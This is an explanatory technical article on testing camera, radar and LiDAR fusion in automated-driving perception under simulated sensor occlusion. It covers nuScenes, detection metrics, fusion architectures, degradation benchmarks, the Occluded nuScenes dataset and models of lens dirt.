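# Testing sensor fusion in automated driving under controlled camera, radar and LiDAR occlusion

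## How automated vehicles combine cameras, radar and LiDAR

Sensor fusion combines data from different kinds of sensor, usually cameras, radar and LiDAR (light detection and ranging), into one estimate of what surrounds the vehicle. The perception system, the software that produces this estimate, locates cars, pedestrians and other objects in three dimensions and passes the result to the software that plans the vehicle's path. Engineers use several kinds of sensor partly because each measures something the others miss, and partly in the hope that the rest can compensate when dirt, rain or a fault impairs one of them. Researchers test whether they can by degrading one sensor's data by a known amount and measuring how much worse the fused estimate becomes. However, researchers evaluate most fusion models on clean data, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion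 on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025).

### What each sensor measures

A camera records colour, texture and edges in a grid of pixels, which makes it the best of the three sensors for identifying objects. A single image does not measure distance, however. Each pixel shows the direction light came from but not how far it travelled, so a small object nearby can fill the same pixels as a large one far away. Software has to estimate depth from appearance, and errors in depth become errors in the object's estimated position.

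LiDAR emits infrared laser pulses and measures their reflections to produce a point cloud, a set of points with three coordinates each (*SoK*, 2026). The positions are accurate to centimetres, but the points carry no colour and become sparse quickly with distance. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical range of 50 to 150 metres. In its recordings, an object 3 metres away can contain 12,000 LiDAR points, and an object 80 metres away at most about 100.

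Radar sends out radio waves to measure distance and velocity, and it reaches 200 to 300 metres. It measures velocity through the Doppler effect, the shift in frequency that a moving object causes. Radar returns are sparser and less precisely placed than LiDAR returns. Objects in the same recordings have up to 40 radar returns at 10 metres and 10 at 50 metres. Newer "4D" radars also measure elevation.

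### The nuScenes dataset

Most of the research on three-sensor perception uses one collection of recordings, nuScenes. Caesar and colleagues, at the company nuTonomy, drove two identically equipped small electric cars through Boston and Singapore and picked out 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each by hand. The cars carried these sensors:

| Sensor | Number | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 6 | 1600 × 900 pixels, 12 images per second |
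| LiDAR | 1 | 32 beams, 20 rotations per second, up to 1.4 million points per second, range up to 70 m |
| Radar | 5 | 13 readings per second, range up to 250 m, velocity accurate to 0.1 km/h |

Annotators drew a 3D box around every visible object from 23 classes at two moments in each second of recording. These moments, about 40,000 in total, are called key frames or samples. The usual split is 700 scenes for training, 150 for validation and 150 for a final test. The validation scenes contain 6,019 key frames.

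nuScenes is important in this field mainly because it includes radar. KITTI, the pioneering dataset from Karlsruhe, and the large Waymo Open Dataset both have cameras and LiDAR but no radar. Kumar and colleagues cite the radar, full-circle coverage and more varied weather as reasons for choosing nuScenes, and *OmniScene* (2025) still describes it as a standard benchmark. Its variety of conditions is limited, however. About 19% of the key frames show rain and 12% night, and Kumar and colleagues found too few cases of severe fog, heavy rain or dirty lenses for a controlled study.

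### How researchers score a detector

A detector outputs a list of 3D boxes, each with a class and a confidence. Scoring the list requires a rule for when a box counts as correct, and the traditional rule uses intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Here A is the predicted footprint on the ground and B is the true one; the three-dimensional version uses volumes instead of areas. If a car is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the predicted box is the same size but 1 metre too far forward, the two share 6 square metres and together cover 10, so the IoU is 0.6. The KITTI threshold for cars is 0.7, so this box would not count as a correct detection. For a pedestrian with a footprint 0.6 metres square, an error of 0.6 metres reduces the IoU to zero.

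Caesar and colleagues dropped IoU matching because camera-based detectors misplace objects by more than LiDAR-based ones. With IoU matching, the camera-based detectors would all score zero on pedestrians and bicycles, so they could not be ranked. nuScenes counts a box as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre, measured on the ground. The benchmark uses distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

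Average precision (AP) then summarises the whole list. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector has found. Suppose a street holds four cars and a detector outputs five boxes. Going down the list from the most confident box gives:

| Box | Correct within 2 m? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
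| 2 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each correct box adds a step 0.25 wide, so the area is 0.25 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75), or about 0.69. The nuScenes version ignores the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10% and rescales the rest, which gives roughly 0.65 for a curve drawn as steps. If the fourth box drifts to 3 metres from its car, it still counts as correct at the 4-metre distance but fails at 2 metres, where the simple area drops to 0.50. A degraded sensor can therefore lower AP without making the detector miss any object outright.

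Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the ten classes of the detection task and the four distances. It takes no account of whether a box has the right size, heading or speed. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) adds that information. For boxes that match within 2 metres, it uses five average errors: position in metres, size (one minus the IoU after alignment), orientation in radians, velocity in metres per second, and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing (one minus the accuracy). The formula is:

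NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

The sum runs over the five errors, so mAP makes up half of the score. *Cross Modal Transformer* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists a test-set mAP of 0.702 for BEVFusion, a network described below, with errors of 0.261, 0.239, 0.329, 0.260 and 0.134. Subtracting each error from 1 and adding the results gives 3.777, so the NDS is (3.510 + 3.777) / 10 = 0.729. Many papers print the same scores as percentages.

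An early comparison by Caesar and colleagues shows why both mAP and NDS matter. The camera detector MonoDIS and the LiDAR detector PointPillars had almost equal mAP (30.4% and 30.5%), but PointPillars had a higher NDS (45.3% against 38.4%). MonoDIS misplaced objects by 74 centimetres on average, compared with 52 for PointPillars, and its velocity error was 1.55 metres per second, compared with 0.32. But MonoDIS was far better at detecting bicycles, whose thin frames return few laser pulses (24.5% AP against 1.1%).

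Some networks also label each cell of a map of the ground as road, pavement or pedestrian crossing, a task called segmentation. Researchers compute the IoU between the predicted and true area of each class, and average these values over all classes to get the mean IoU (mIoU).

### Early, mid-level and late fusion

Fusion methods differ in how much each sensor's data are processed before being combined. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, distinguish three levels. Early fusion combines raw measurements in one geometric frame, for example by giving each LiDAR point the colour of the pixel it falls on. This preserves the most detail, but it needs high bandwidth, strict timing and very good calibration, since an angular error that is barely noticeable in an image becomes a large position error at long range.

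Mid-level fusion runs a separate neural network on each sensor's data to produce features, which are lists of numbers that describe what is at each place, and then merges the features. Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor's data and merges the resulting boxes, for instance by pairing a LiDAR box with a camera box when their IoU in the image exceeds a threshold. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) lists robustness to missing data as a strength of late fusion and inconsistent decisions as one of its drawbacks. Gammelli and colleagues add that once a detector has output its boxes, later stages have little chance to recover an object it missed.

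The boundaries between early, mid-level and late fusion are not firm. PointPainting runs a segmentation network on the image and attaches its class scores to the LiDAR points. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) reports that many authors class it as early fusion, while others put it between early and mid-level. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most recent camera-radar models use mid-level fusion. However, it classes a network that joins features from two separate encoders as late fusion, which is mid-level by Gammelli and colleagues' definition. HydraFusion, a hybrid described in *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025), switches between levels according to the driving scene. The label alone is therefore a poor guide to how a system will behave when a sensor fails, so one has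 to look at the architecture.

### BEVFusion step by step

Kumar and colleagues chose BEVFusion, a mid-level design from 2022, for their occlusion study because it processes camera and LiDAR data separately until late in the chain, which lets researchers disturb either input and trace the effect. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) designed BEVFusion to address a weakness of methods like PointPainting, which attach image information to LiDAR points. With a 32-beam LiDAR, fewer than 5% of camera features line up with any LiDAR point, and these methods discard the rest. BEVFusion instead converts both sensors' features to a bird's-eye view (BEV), a grid on the ground around the vehicle, seen from above.

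The camera branch takes six images, each reduced to 704 × 256 pixels. An image network turns each one into a coarser map of 88 × 32 positions, with a feature vector at each position. Because the images don't record distance, the network predicts a probability for each of 118 possible depths between 1 and 60 metres. It then places a copy of the feature vector at each depth along the camera ray, multiplied by the probability of that depth. If the network assigns 70% to 20 metres and 30% to 20.5 metres, the point at 20 metres receives 0.7 times the vector and the point at 20.5 metres receives 0.3 times the vector. Six cameras yield about 2 million such points per frame. The network sorts them into square ground cells, for example 0.4 metres wide, and adds up everything in a cell regardless of height. This pooling step at first took more than half a second, which is too slow for driving. Because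 the cameras are fixed to the car, Liu and colleagues could compute in advance which cell each point belongs to. This and a faster summing routine cut the time to 12 milliseconds.

The LiDAR branch does not have to estimate depth, because LiDAR measures it directly. The branch divides space into small boxes called voxels, which are 7.5 centimetres wide for detection. It then computes features for them with a 3D network and flattens the result along the vertical axis. Detectors on nuScenes commonly merge the current LiDAR sweep with the previous nine to get a denser point cloud. In Caesar and colleagues' tests, using ten sweeps instead of one raised the mAP of PointPillars from 21.9% to 28.8%.

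Both branches now have a map of the same ground. BEVFusion concatenates the two maps, so that each cell holds its camera features followed by its LiDAR features, and feeds the result to a convolutional encoder, a network that processes every cell together with its neighbours. The encoder can therefore learn to correct for wrong depth estimates, which put camera features a cell or two away from the LiDAR features of the same object. A detection head then produces a heat map for each class, with peaks at the likely centres of objects, and estimates the size, rotation and velocity for each peak. The design has no separate input for the condition of a sensor, so features from a covered lens reach the encoder by the same route as features from a clean one.

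Liu and colleagues trained versions with one sensor and with both, on a shortened schedule and with clean data:

| Input | Detection mAP | Detection NDS | Map segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | 57.6 | 64.9 | 48.6 |
| Cameras only | 33.3 | 40.2 | 56.6 |
| Both | 66.4 | 69.5 | 62.7 |

LiDAR is by far the stronger sensor for detecting objects but the weaker one for mapping the road. A test that blocks one sensor and measures only object detection therefore provides little evidence of how well the vehicle can still locate the road.

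Radar data can be added to the same kind of grid as extra features that provide long range and velocity. *Simple-BEV* (2022) lets designers choose whether to use all of the radar's measurements or only a yes-or-no map of where returns fell, whether to filter the data, and how many sweeps to accumulate.

### Forward and backward projection

BEVFusion uses forward projection to move camera features from the pixels into a grid on the ground. In *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, Philion and Fidler (2020) introduced the version that uses a probability for each depth. This method leaves gaps in the grid because camera rays spread apart with distance. In *FB-BEV*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that with the method's default settings on nuScenes, only half of the grid cells receive any image features.

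Backward projection starts from the grid. For each cell, the network takes points at several heights, uses the camera's calibration to find the pixel where each point would appear, and retrieves the features there. *BEVFormer* (2022) is the standard example. Every cell that a camera can see gets filled, but all the points along one ray fall on the same pixel and get the same features. An object therefore leaves a streak in the grid, and the detector may report several boxes along it for one car. *Simple-BEV* found forward projection slightly better at short distances and backward projection slightly better at long ones. Li and colleagues combined the two methods, using predicted depth to reduce the weight of unlikely matches.

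In both methods, one pixel can affect a line of cells running outwards from the car, so a patch of dirt on a lens disturbs a wedge of the grid that widens with distance.

### Fusion by attention

BEVFusion fills in the whole grid before detecting objects, whereas another family of networks starts with candidate objects. Each candidate is an object query, a vector that represents one possible object. The network gathers information about that object through attention. It compares the query with the available features, converts the similarities into weights, and adds the weighted features to the query. A small network then converts each query into either a class and a box or the label "no object".

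*TransFusion* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2022) computes a heat map from the LiDAR features and turns its strongest peaks into queries. One attention layer gathers LiDAR features and predicts initial boxes. A second layer projects each box into the camera image and gathers image features around it, giving less weight to those farther from the box's centre. Bai and colleagues call this soft association. In the older hard association, calibration ties each LiDAR point to exactly one pixel, so a small calibration error can match the point to a background pixel. *TransFusion* also uses image features to help choose the queries, for objects that few laser pulses hit.

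Yan and colleagues' Cross Modal Transformer (CMT) treats camera and LiDAR more equally. Its queries start from points spread through the space around the car, regardless of the sensor data. The network labels each camera and LiDAR feature with an encoding of its possible 3D position and joins all the features into one list. Each query attends to the entire list at once. *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding...* (2024) writes this as Z = f(Q, [X_L; X_C]), where Q is the set of queries, X_L and X_C are the LiDAR and camera features, the semicolon means they are joined, and f is the stack of attention layers.

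With clean data, the three designs score within three points of one another on the nuScenes validation set, with an mAP of 67.5% for TransFusion, 68.5% for BEVFusion and 70.3% for CMT. They differ far more in the information they retain if the LiDAR returns nothing. TransFusion loses the heat map it draws its queries from, BEVFusion keeps a full camera map next to an empty LiDAR map, and CMT keeps all its queries, but they can attend only to camera features.

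## What controlled sensor occlusion is and why benchmarks rarely test it

Sensor occlusion is the loss or distortion of a sensor's data because something covers or blocks the sensor itself, such as mud on a camera lens, a film of water on the glass or snow packed over a radar. The obstruction moves with the car, so it affects the same part of the sensor's view until it falls off or someone removes it. Papers on driving also use "occlusion" when one object hides another from a working sensor, as when a parked van hides a child. That is scene occlusion, which is common in any driving dataset. From here on, "occlusion" alone means sensor occlusion.

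### Occlusion and other kinds of degradation

Degradation is any worsening of sensor data, and occlusion is only one cause. Rain, snow and fog in the air weaken or scatter signals between the sensor and the objects. A hardware failure, such as a broken connection, can stop a camera from sending images even when its lens is clean. Misalignment leaves each sensor's data intact but shifts them in space or time relative to the other sensors' data. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Yu et al., 2022) attributes misalignment to vibration, loose mountings and unstable onboard computers.

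Unlike dirt, which lands anywhere, a deliberate attack is chosen to cause the worst error. A sticker placed on a lens to hide pedestrians would be both an occlusion and an attack. The review *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) notes that attack studies do not necessarily focus on natural corruption, so their results are weak evidence about dirty sensors.

Some cases are harder to classify. When a truck drives alongside the car and fills the left side of the LiDAR's view, the LiDAR loses everything behind the truck, but its pulses return from the truck itself as a dense wall of points. This is scene occlusion. If mud covered the left side of the LiDAR's housing instead, the truck would disappear too, and the planning software might mistake the gap for free road. *Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025), a modified version of the nuScenes dataset,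 deletes every LiDAR point on one side of the car and describes this as a blind spot of the kind that large vehicles cause. A real truck would still return points of its own, so the deletion better imitates a covered housing.

Fog is sensor occlusion only when it forms on the lens, though a car in a fog bank may well have fog both on the lens and in the air. Condensation on one lens blurs near and distant objects alike and leaves the LiDAR and the other cameras unaffected, whereas fog in the air affects cameras and LiDAR together and hides distant objects more than near ones. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates fog in the air at a visibility of 300, 150 or 50 metres and matches the images to the point cloud. Occluded nuScenes imitates fog on the lens by blurring patches of the image.

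Occluded nuScenes also counts Gaussian noise as a radar occlusion. A script shifts every radar point by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 2 metres, but it removes no points and leaves no direction blind. The paper attributes this noise to heavy rain and fog, which makes it weather degradation rather than occlusion. Good results on this test show that a network can tolerate imprecise radar positions, but not how it would perform with a blocked radar.

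Yu and colleagues describe a case that is neither kind of occlusion, because nothing covered the LiDAR or blocked its view. On a rainy day, the LiDAR recorded a normal set of points from a white car but almost none from a black car beside it, because the black car reflected too little light. The cause can't be identified from the missing points alone, since dirt, rain, dark paint and a fault can all thin out a point cloud. Whether missing points count as occlusion depends on their cause, and one rule for deleting points can imitate several causes.

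### Absent and corrupted sensors

Unlike an absent sensor, a corrupted-but-present sensor still delivers data, but the data are wrong or partial and usually come without a warning. Software can easily check whether an image has arrived, but it is much harder to check whether the dark area on the left is mud or a wall. A frozen camera is an extreme case, because every image looks perfect but shows the street as it was some time ago. According to Yu and colleagues, a sensor's data can in rare cases stay frozen for more than a minute.

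Tests that remove a sensor often feed the network corrupted data instead, because most networks expect an input of a fixed form. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (Hao, Wei and colleagues, 2024) simulates the loss of all cameras by setting every pixel to zero, so the network receives six black images. For a total LiDAR failure, it keeps a single point, because the networks cannot run on an empty point cloud. Radar data is also ambiguous, because a blocked radar and a radar facing an empty road can both return very few points.

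### Controlled, parameterised and reproducible

Kumar and colleagues describe their degradations as controlled, parameterised and reproducible. A test is controlled if the inputs being compared differ only in the degradation, so that any change in the score must come from it. It is parameterised if stated numbers, such as 30% of points or a 60-degree sector, set the strength of the degradation. It is reproducible if another group can generate exactly the same degraded data.

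Setting the percentage of points to remove does not by itself make random dropout controlled or reproducible. If a script removes 90% of a radar's points and picks them afresh on each run, a second group that enters the same percentage will lose different points. If a car 50 metres away has ten radar returns, each with a 90% chance of removal, all ten disappear in about 35% of runs (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). When researchers test two networks in separate runs, there is then a 45% chance (2 × 0.35 × 0.65) that one network gets at least one return from this car and the other gets none, so part of any difference between their results would be luck. Most of this luck averages out over the whole nuScenes validation set, but it can still distort results for rare classes and comparisons of single frames.

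Two groups can produce the same degraded data by using the same random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, as long as they run the same code in compatible software. Releasing the degraded files removes that condition and makes the data easier to use. Beemelmanns and colleagues wrote a tool that converts nuScenes into a degraded copy. They criticise Yu and colleagues' benchmark for altering the data only as the network loads them, which ties the test to particular detection software.

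### The argument for controlled tests

The case for degrading data on purpose rests on four premises:

1. Recordings from well-kept test vehicles contain few badly soiled sensors.
2. The natural cases that do exist have no clean twin, meaning a recording of the same moment with a clean sensor.
3. Nobody measured how badly the sensor was soiled.
4. Scores on clean data do not show how much a network relies on each sensor.

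If these claims are true, researchers have to degrade a sensor themselves, by a known amount, to learn how fused perception depends on it.

There is good evidence that soiling is rare in public datasets. Yu and colleagues point out that the popular ones come from expensive vehicles designed to minimise hardware errors. Kumar and colleagues found too few severe cases in nuScenes for their BEVFusion study. Companies that operate large fleets may have many recordings of dirty sensors, but outside researchers do not have access to them.

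Even with plenty of recordings from dirty sensors, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the dirt without a clean recording of the same scene. If a detector scores 60% on ordinary frames and 50% on frames from a dirty lens, the dirt may be responsible. But lenses get dirty in rain and spray, when the light is also poor and the traffic different, and these could also lower the score. Simulation changes only the sensor data and keeps the street, traffic and light the same. The labels stay valid because, as Yu and colleagues note, objects do not move when a sensor malfunctions. A clean camera mounted next to the dirty one would record nearly the same scene, but this requires a specially equipped vehicle.

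Unknown severity matters because detection accuracy may not fall in proportion to the amount of dirt. In Kumar and colleagues' BEVFusion study, removing 60% of the LiDAR points lowered the LiDAR-only version's mAP by 8 points, and going from 60% to 90% lowered it by another 23. A recording labelled only "dirty LiDAR" could have any of these levels of occlusion.

The evidence about clean scores is more mixed. In *MSC-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested six camera-LiDAR detectors. Is-Fusion had the highest NDS on clean data, 74.0 against 72.9 for CMT, but under degradation it kept an average of 62% of its score while CMT kept 67%. Their degraded scores were therefore about 46 and 49, which reverses their order. Hao and colleagues found a larger reversal among networks that map lane dividers, crossings and road edges. Of two that fuse cameras and LiDAR, HIMap scored 74.3% mAP on clean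 data and MapTR 62.5%, but HIMap kept 42% of its score and MapTR 57%, which leaves them at about 31% and 36% mAP.

In the same study, though, the camera-only networks that scored best on clean data were generally also the most robust, and the LiDAR-only networks showed a similar pattern. Rankings on clean data therefore seem to be misleading mainly for fusion networks, which can gain accuracy by relying heavily on one sensor. Yu and colleagues propose as a standard that when one sensor fails, a fused detector should do no worse than a detector that uses only the other sensor. Testing this requires disabling or degrading one sensor at a time.

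### Objections

The main objection to controlled tests is that they are artificial. A network may fail because pasted dirt has unnatural edges, or succeed because simulated blur is milder than real mud. Kumar and colleagues concede that the occlusions in their dataset only approximate real ones, and they call the highest dropout rates stress tests. They inspected the altered images by eye and calculated how much these differed from the clean originals. That calculation measures how much the images changed, but not how closely they resemble images from a dirty lens. They also treat the lower scores of three networks as confirmation that the occlusions simulate real disturbances, but black squares in random places would lower the scores too.

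Yu and colleagues made simulated camera occlusion more realistic by using real mud. They sprayed it on a transparent film, put the film over a lens, photographed a white background, and cut out the spots to paste onto street images. The shapes of the spots are real, though the way they blend with the street is not. Such tests seem more trustworthy for comparisons, such as which of two networks loses more performance from the same missing data, than for predicting how well a car with a dirty lens will perform.

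Another objection is that such faults are rare in practice. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this but degrade every frame of a dataset, so their score describes how well a system perceives once a sensor is blocked. Estimating risk from that score would also require knowing how often sensors get blocked and for how long.

An average over many degradations also depends on which ones a benchmark includes. In Hao and colleagues' study, multiplying each network's clean score by the average share it retains under degradation gives 36 for MapTR and 31 for HIMap. *MSC-Bench* lists the same clean scores as that study but uses a different mix of degradations, and the same calculation gives 35 for MapTR and 37 for HIMap. Which network ranks higher can therefore depend on the test conditions, which is a reason to report each degradation separately.

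Leaving the labels unchanged also has a drawback. If a script deletes every point and pixel that shows a cyclist, the benchmark still counts a miss, although no network could find the cyclist in that frame. Counting the miss is correct from a safety standpoint, because the cyclist is still there, but it makes a perfect score impossible at high severity, and nobody knows the best achievable score.

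### What existing benchmarks cover

Researchers have built several benchmarks for degraded camera and LiDAR data since 2022. Yu and colleagues built nuScenes-R and Waymo-R, and Hao and colleagues built MapBench. In 2023, Dong and colleagues published KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and a version for Waymo. According to *RoboFusion* (2024), Dong and colleagues degraded only the validation data and left the training data clean.

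| Benchmark | Year | Task | Degradations | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes-R, Waymo-R | 2022 | Object detection | 7, including missing cameras, mud on the lens, a narrower LiDAR view and misalignment | None |
| KITTI-C, nuScenes-C | 2023 | Object detection | 27 for camera and LiDAR | None |
| MultiCorrupt | 2024 | Object detection | 10 at three strengths, including fog, snow, missing cameras and fewer LiDAR beams | None |
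| MapBench | 2024 | Map construction | 29 at three strengths: 8 for cameras, 8 for LiDAR and 13 for fusion | None |
| MSC-Bench | 2025 | Object detection and map construction | 16 at three strengths, 6 of which affect camera and LiDAR separately but at the same time | None |

None of the 89 degradations in the table affects radar, although every row except the first two relies solely on nuScenes, the only dataset in the table with radar data. *Robo3D* (2023) covers eight degradations at three strengths, but only for LiDAR.

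One likely reason is that researchers test the networks that lead the rankings, and those use LiDAR. Morales and Habibi (2025), in *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera-Radar Datasets*, found that the top 67 entries on the nuScenes detection leaderboard all used LiDAR and that the best camera-radar method ranked below them. Continued use of the older benchmarks also helps preserve the gap. In September 2026, *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* still tested robustness on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C.

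Even for cameras and LiDAR, most of these degradations are not occlusion. MultiCorrupt, MapBench and MSC-Bench include darkness, snow, blur, lost frames or interference between LiDARs, but no dirt on the lens. The mud in nuScenes-R and Waymo-R is an exception. Yu and colleagues also test a narrower LiDAR view, which they say can result from temporary occlusion of the sensor or from a car having only a forward-facing LiDAR.

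### Occluded nuScenes

Kumar and colleagues, at the University of Limerick, the car-parts supplier Valeo and Queen Mary University of London, released Occluded nuScenes in October 2025 to extend such tests to all three sensors. It contains ten degradations. The last column of this table applies the definitions above to the causes that the authors give:

| Sensor | Change to the data | Cause given by the authors | Category |
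|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Patches of dirt | Mud, dust or road debris on the lens | Occlusion |
| Camera | Streaks, blur and droplets | Water on the lens | Occlusion |
| Camera | Blurred areas | Fog, mist or humidity on the lens | Occlusion |
| Camera | Thin lines | Scratches on the lens | Borderline, since the lens itself is damaged |
| Radar | One of five radars removed | Hardware or communication fault | Hardware failure |
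| Radar | A share of points removed | Obstacles, interference or clutter | Mixed |
| Radar | Random shifts in position | Heavy rain and fog | Weather |
| LiDAR | All points on one side removed | Large vehicles or infrastructure | Scene occlusion |
| LiDAR | All points within an angle removed | Vehicles or infrastructure | Scene occlusion |
| LiDAR | A share of points removed | Fog or heavy rain | Weather |

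The paper does not attribute any of the six radar and LiDAR degradations to dirt, snow or ice on the sensor. Some of them can still represent these conditions. For example, removing a whole radar can represent one covered in packed snow, and removing LiDAR points within an angular range can represent a patch of mud on the housing. Researchers who use the dataset this way have to make and justify these comparisons themselves.

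The camera data come as finished images, 310 GB for the full dataset and about 4 GB for the "mini" version, a small sample of nuScenes. Folders, file names and timestamps match the original, so users can swap in the altered images without changing their software. For radar and LiDAR, the group released only scripts, because altered copies of every sweep would take too much space. All labels, including boxes, object classes and maps, are unchanged.

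This difference in format affects how reproducible the tests are. Everyone who downloads the images gets the same dirt in the same places. The scripts that remove a side or an angle of the LiDAR data involve no randomness, so they should also give everyone the same result. The other four radar and LiDAR degradations use random draws, and the paper mentions no seed. Unless users fix and publish a seed, those four are parameterised but neither fully controlled nor reproducible.

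### The validation results

Kumar and colleagues ran Simple-BEV, BEVFusion and BEVCar on the altered data and published one result for each. *BEVCar* (2024) describes a network that fuses cameras and radar to mark vehicles and road areas on the ground grid.

| Network | Task and score | Clean | Occluded | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-BEV | Vehicle segmentation, IoU | 47.4 | 34.3 | 27.6% |
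| BEVCar | Map segmentation, mIoU | 70.9 | 60.1 | 15.2% |
| BEVFusion | Object detection, mAP | 56.6 | 48.6 | 14.1% |

The dataset is designed to apply known amounts of degradation, but its headline results are reported without the type of occlusion behind each drop, its severity or the sensors affected. BEVCar's drop could come from dirty cameras, a missing radar or an average over several tests. The three networks also performed different tasks, so the results do not show that Simple-BEV is the most fragile.

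*Exploring Sensor Impact and Architectural Robustness in Adverse Weather on BEV Perception* (2025), from the same group, reports 53.6% mIoU for BEVCar under camera occlusion, compared with 60.1% in the table. Different occlusion severities could explain the gap, but readers have no way to check.

The BEVFusion row, which shows a 14.1% drop from 56.6% to 48.6%, is more doubtful. For object detection, the paper cites the same group's BEVFusion study, in which Kumar and colleagues report a clean mAP of 68.5% with both sensors, 64.7% with LiDAR alone and 35.6% with cameras alone. None of these is 56.6%, and 48.6% is not among the occluded scores. Both numbers do match the clean map segmentation scores from the original BEVFusion paper, given above, which are 56.6 with cameras alone and 48.6 with LiDAR alone. This may be a coincidence, or the row may compare two sensors on a different task, with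 no occlusion. Until the group publishes the settings behind the row, the drop should not count as a measurement of BEVFusion's robustness.

### Whether the dataset is the first of its kind

Kumar and colleagues call Occluded nuScenes the first multi-sensor occlusion dataset with controlled and reproducible degradations. Morales and Habibi had released a related dataset in May 2025, which alters the camera and radar data in the mini version of nuScenes at noise levels from 0% to 100%. The camera images become blurred, too bright, too dark or grainy. The radar data gain false points, lose weak returns and shift in position. At 100% noise, the radar signal-to-noise ratio is 10 decibels lower than in the original data.

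The two datasets overlap less than this suggests. Morales and Habibi did not include LiDAR or simulate anything on a lens, and they aimed to train a small network to recognise the noise level, not to measure how noise affects fusion. Still, their work shows that parameterised degradation of cameras and radar together was not new in October 2025. Occlusion of more than one sensor was not new either, since nuScenes-R had included real mud masks and a restricted LiDAR view three years earlier, although it applied one fault at a time. More narrowly, Occluded nuScenes does seem to be the first public dataset to offer adjustable degradations for cameras, radar and LiDAR on the same recordings.

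It is uncertain whether the dataset will become a shared standard. Kumar and colleagues posted the paper on 21 October 2025 and revised it two days later. As of December 2026, there appears to be no newer version, and nobody outside the group appears to have published results on the dataset, though smaller uses could easily go unnoticed.

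## Simulating a dirty, wet or scratched camera lens

A camera focused on the road cannot also focus on its own lens, so dirt on the lens appears in the image as a blurry dark or bright patch. Water bends the light and smears the scene behind it. The simplest way to imitate either is to paste a shape onto a recorded image, but the result can look quite different from what a camera with a dirty or wet lens would record.

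### How matter on the glass changes an image

Each pixel collects light through the whole opening of the lens, in a cone about as wide as the opening where it crosses the front glass. A speck of dust narrower than the cone blocks only part of this light, so the pixel gets darker without going black. The same speck also darkens neighbouring pixels, because their cones overlap.

NASA Tech Briefs' *Model of Image Artifacts From Dust Particles* (2008) describes how Reg Willson of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used this geometry to draw artificial dust. His model multiplies each pixel by a transmission factor:

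transmission = 1 − Σ (area of speck / area of cone at the glass)

The sum covers all specks inside the cone. If the cone is 4 millimetres wide and contains one speck 1 millimetre wide, the speck blocks a sixteenth of the light, and a pixel value of 160 falls to 150. With a 2-millimetre opening, the same speck blocks a quarter of the light, the value falls to 120, and the spot is smaller with a clearer edge. Willson's artificial spots resembled those in real photographs of a white target taken at three openings.

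The size of the blur depends on the camera. Suppose the opening is 2 millimetres wide and the dirt sits on a cover 10 millimetres in front of it. Each point of dirt then affects a range of directions about 11 degrees wide, or about 260 pixels in an image that spreads 70 degrees over 1,600 pixels. A fisheye camera covers many more degrees with each pixel, so the same dirt would have a sharper edge.

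Dirt can also brighten an image by scattering sunlight or other stray light towards the sensor. Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, combined the two effects in one equation:

I = I₀ · (α ∗ k) + I_α ∗ k

Here I₀ is the clean image, α is the share of light the dirt lets through at each point, and I_α is the light the dirt adds. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which here blurs the dirt, but not the scene, with the defocus pattern k. Suppose a film of dust lets 60% of the light through and adds 30 brightness levels. A white road marking with a value of 200 becomes 150, and the tarmac next to it goes from 80 to 78. The difference between them shrinks from 120 to 72, but the edge of the marking stays as sharp as before.

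To test a simplified form of this model, Gu and colleagues projected shifted checkerboards onto a scene and photographed it through a dirty lens. The black squares gave off no light, so any brightness there came from the dirt. The model predicts that this added light depends only on the total light reaching the lens. The prediction matched the photographs with an average error of 0.6%. The model assumes thin dirt and fairly even lighting, so it is less reliable for thick mud or when a low sun shines straight onto the lens.

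The equation also describes amounts of light, but most image files store brightness on a nonlinear scale. On one common scale, a pixel value of 60 represents about 22% as much light as a value of 120, so a simulation that halves the stored values imitates dirt that blocks about 78% of the light.

Each water drop acts as a small lens. *Challenges in Object Detection Under Rainy Weather Conditions* cites work by Garg and Nayar showing that a raindrop redirects light from a field of view of about 165 degrees. A drop in front of a dark road can therefore also gather light from the sky and look bright.

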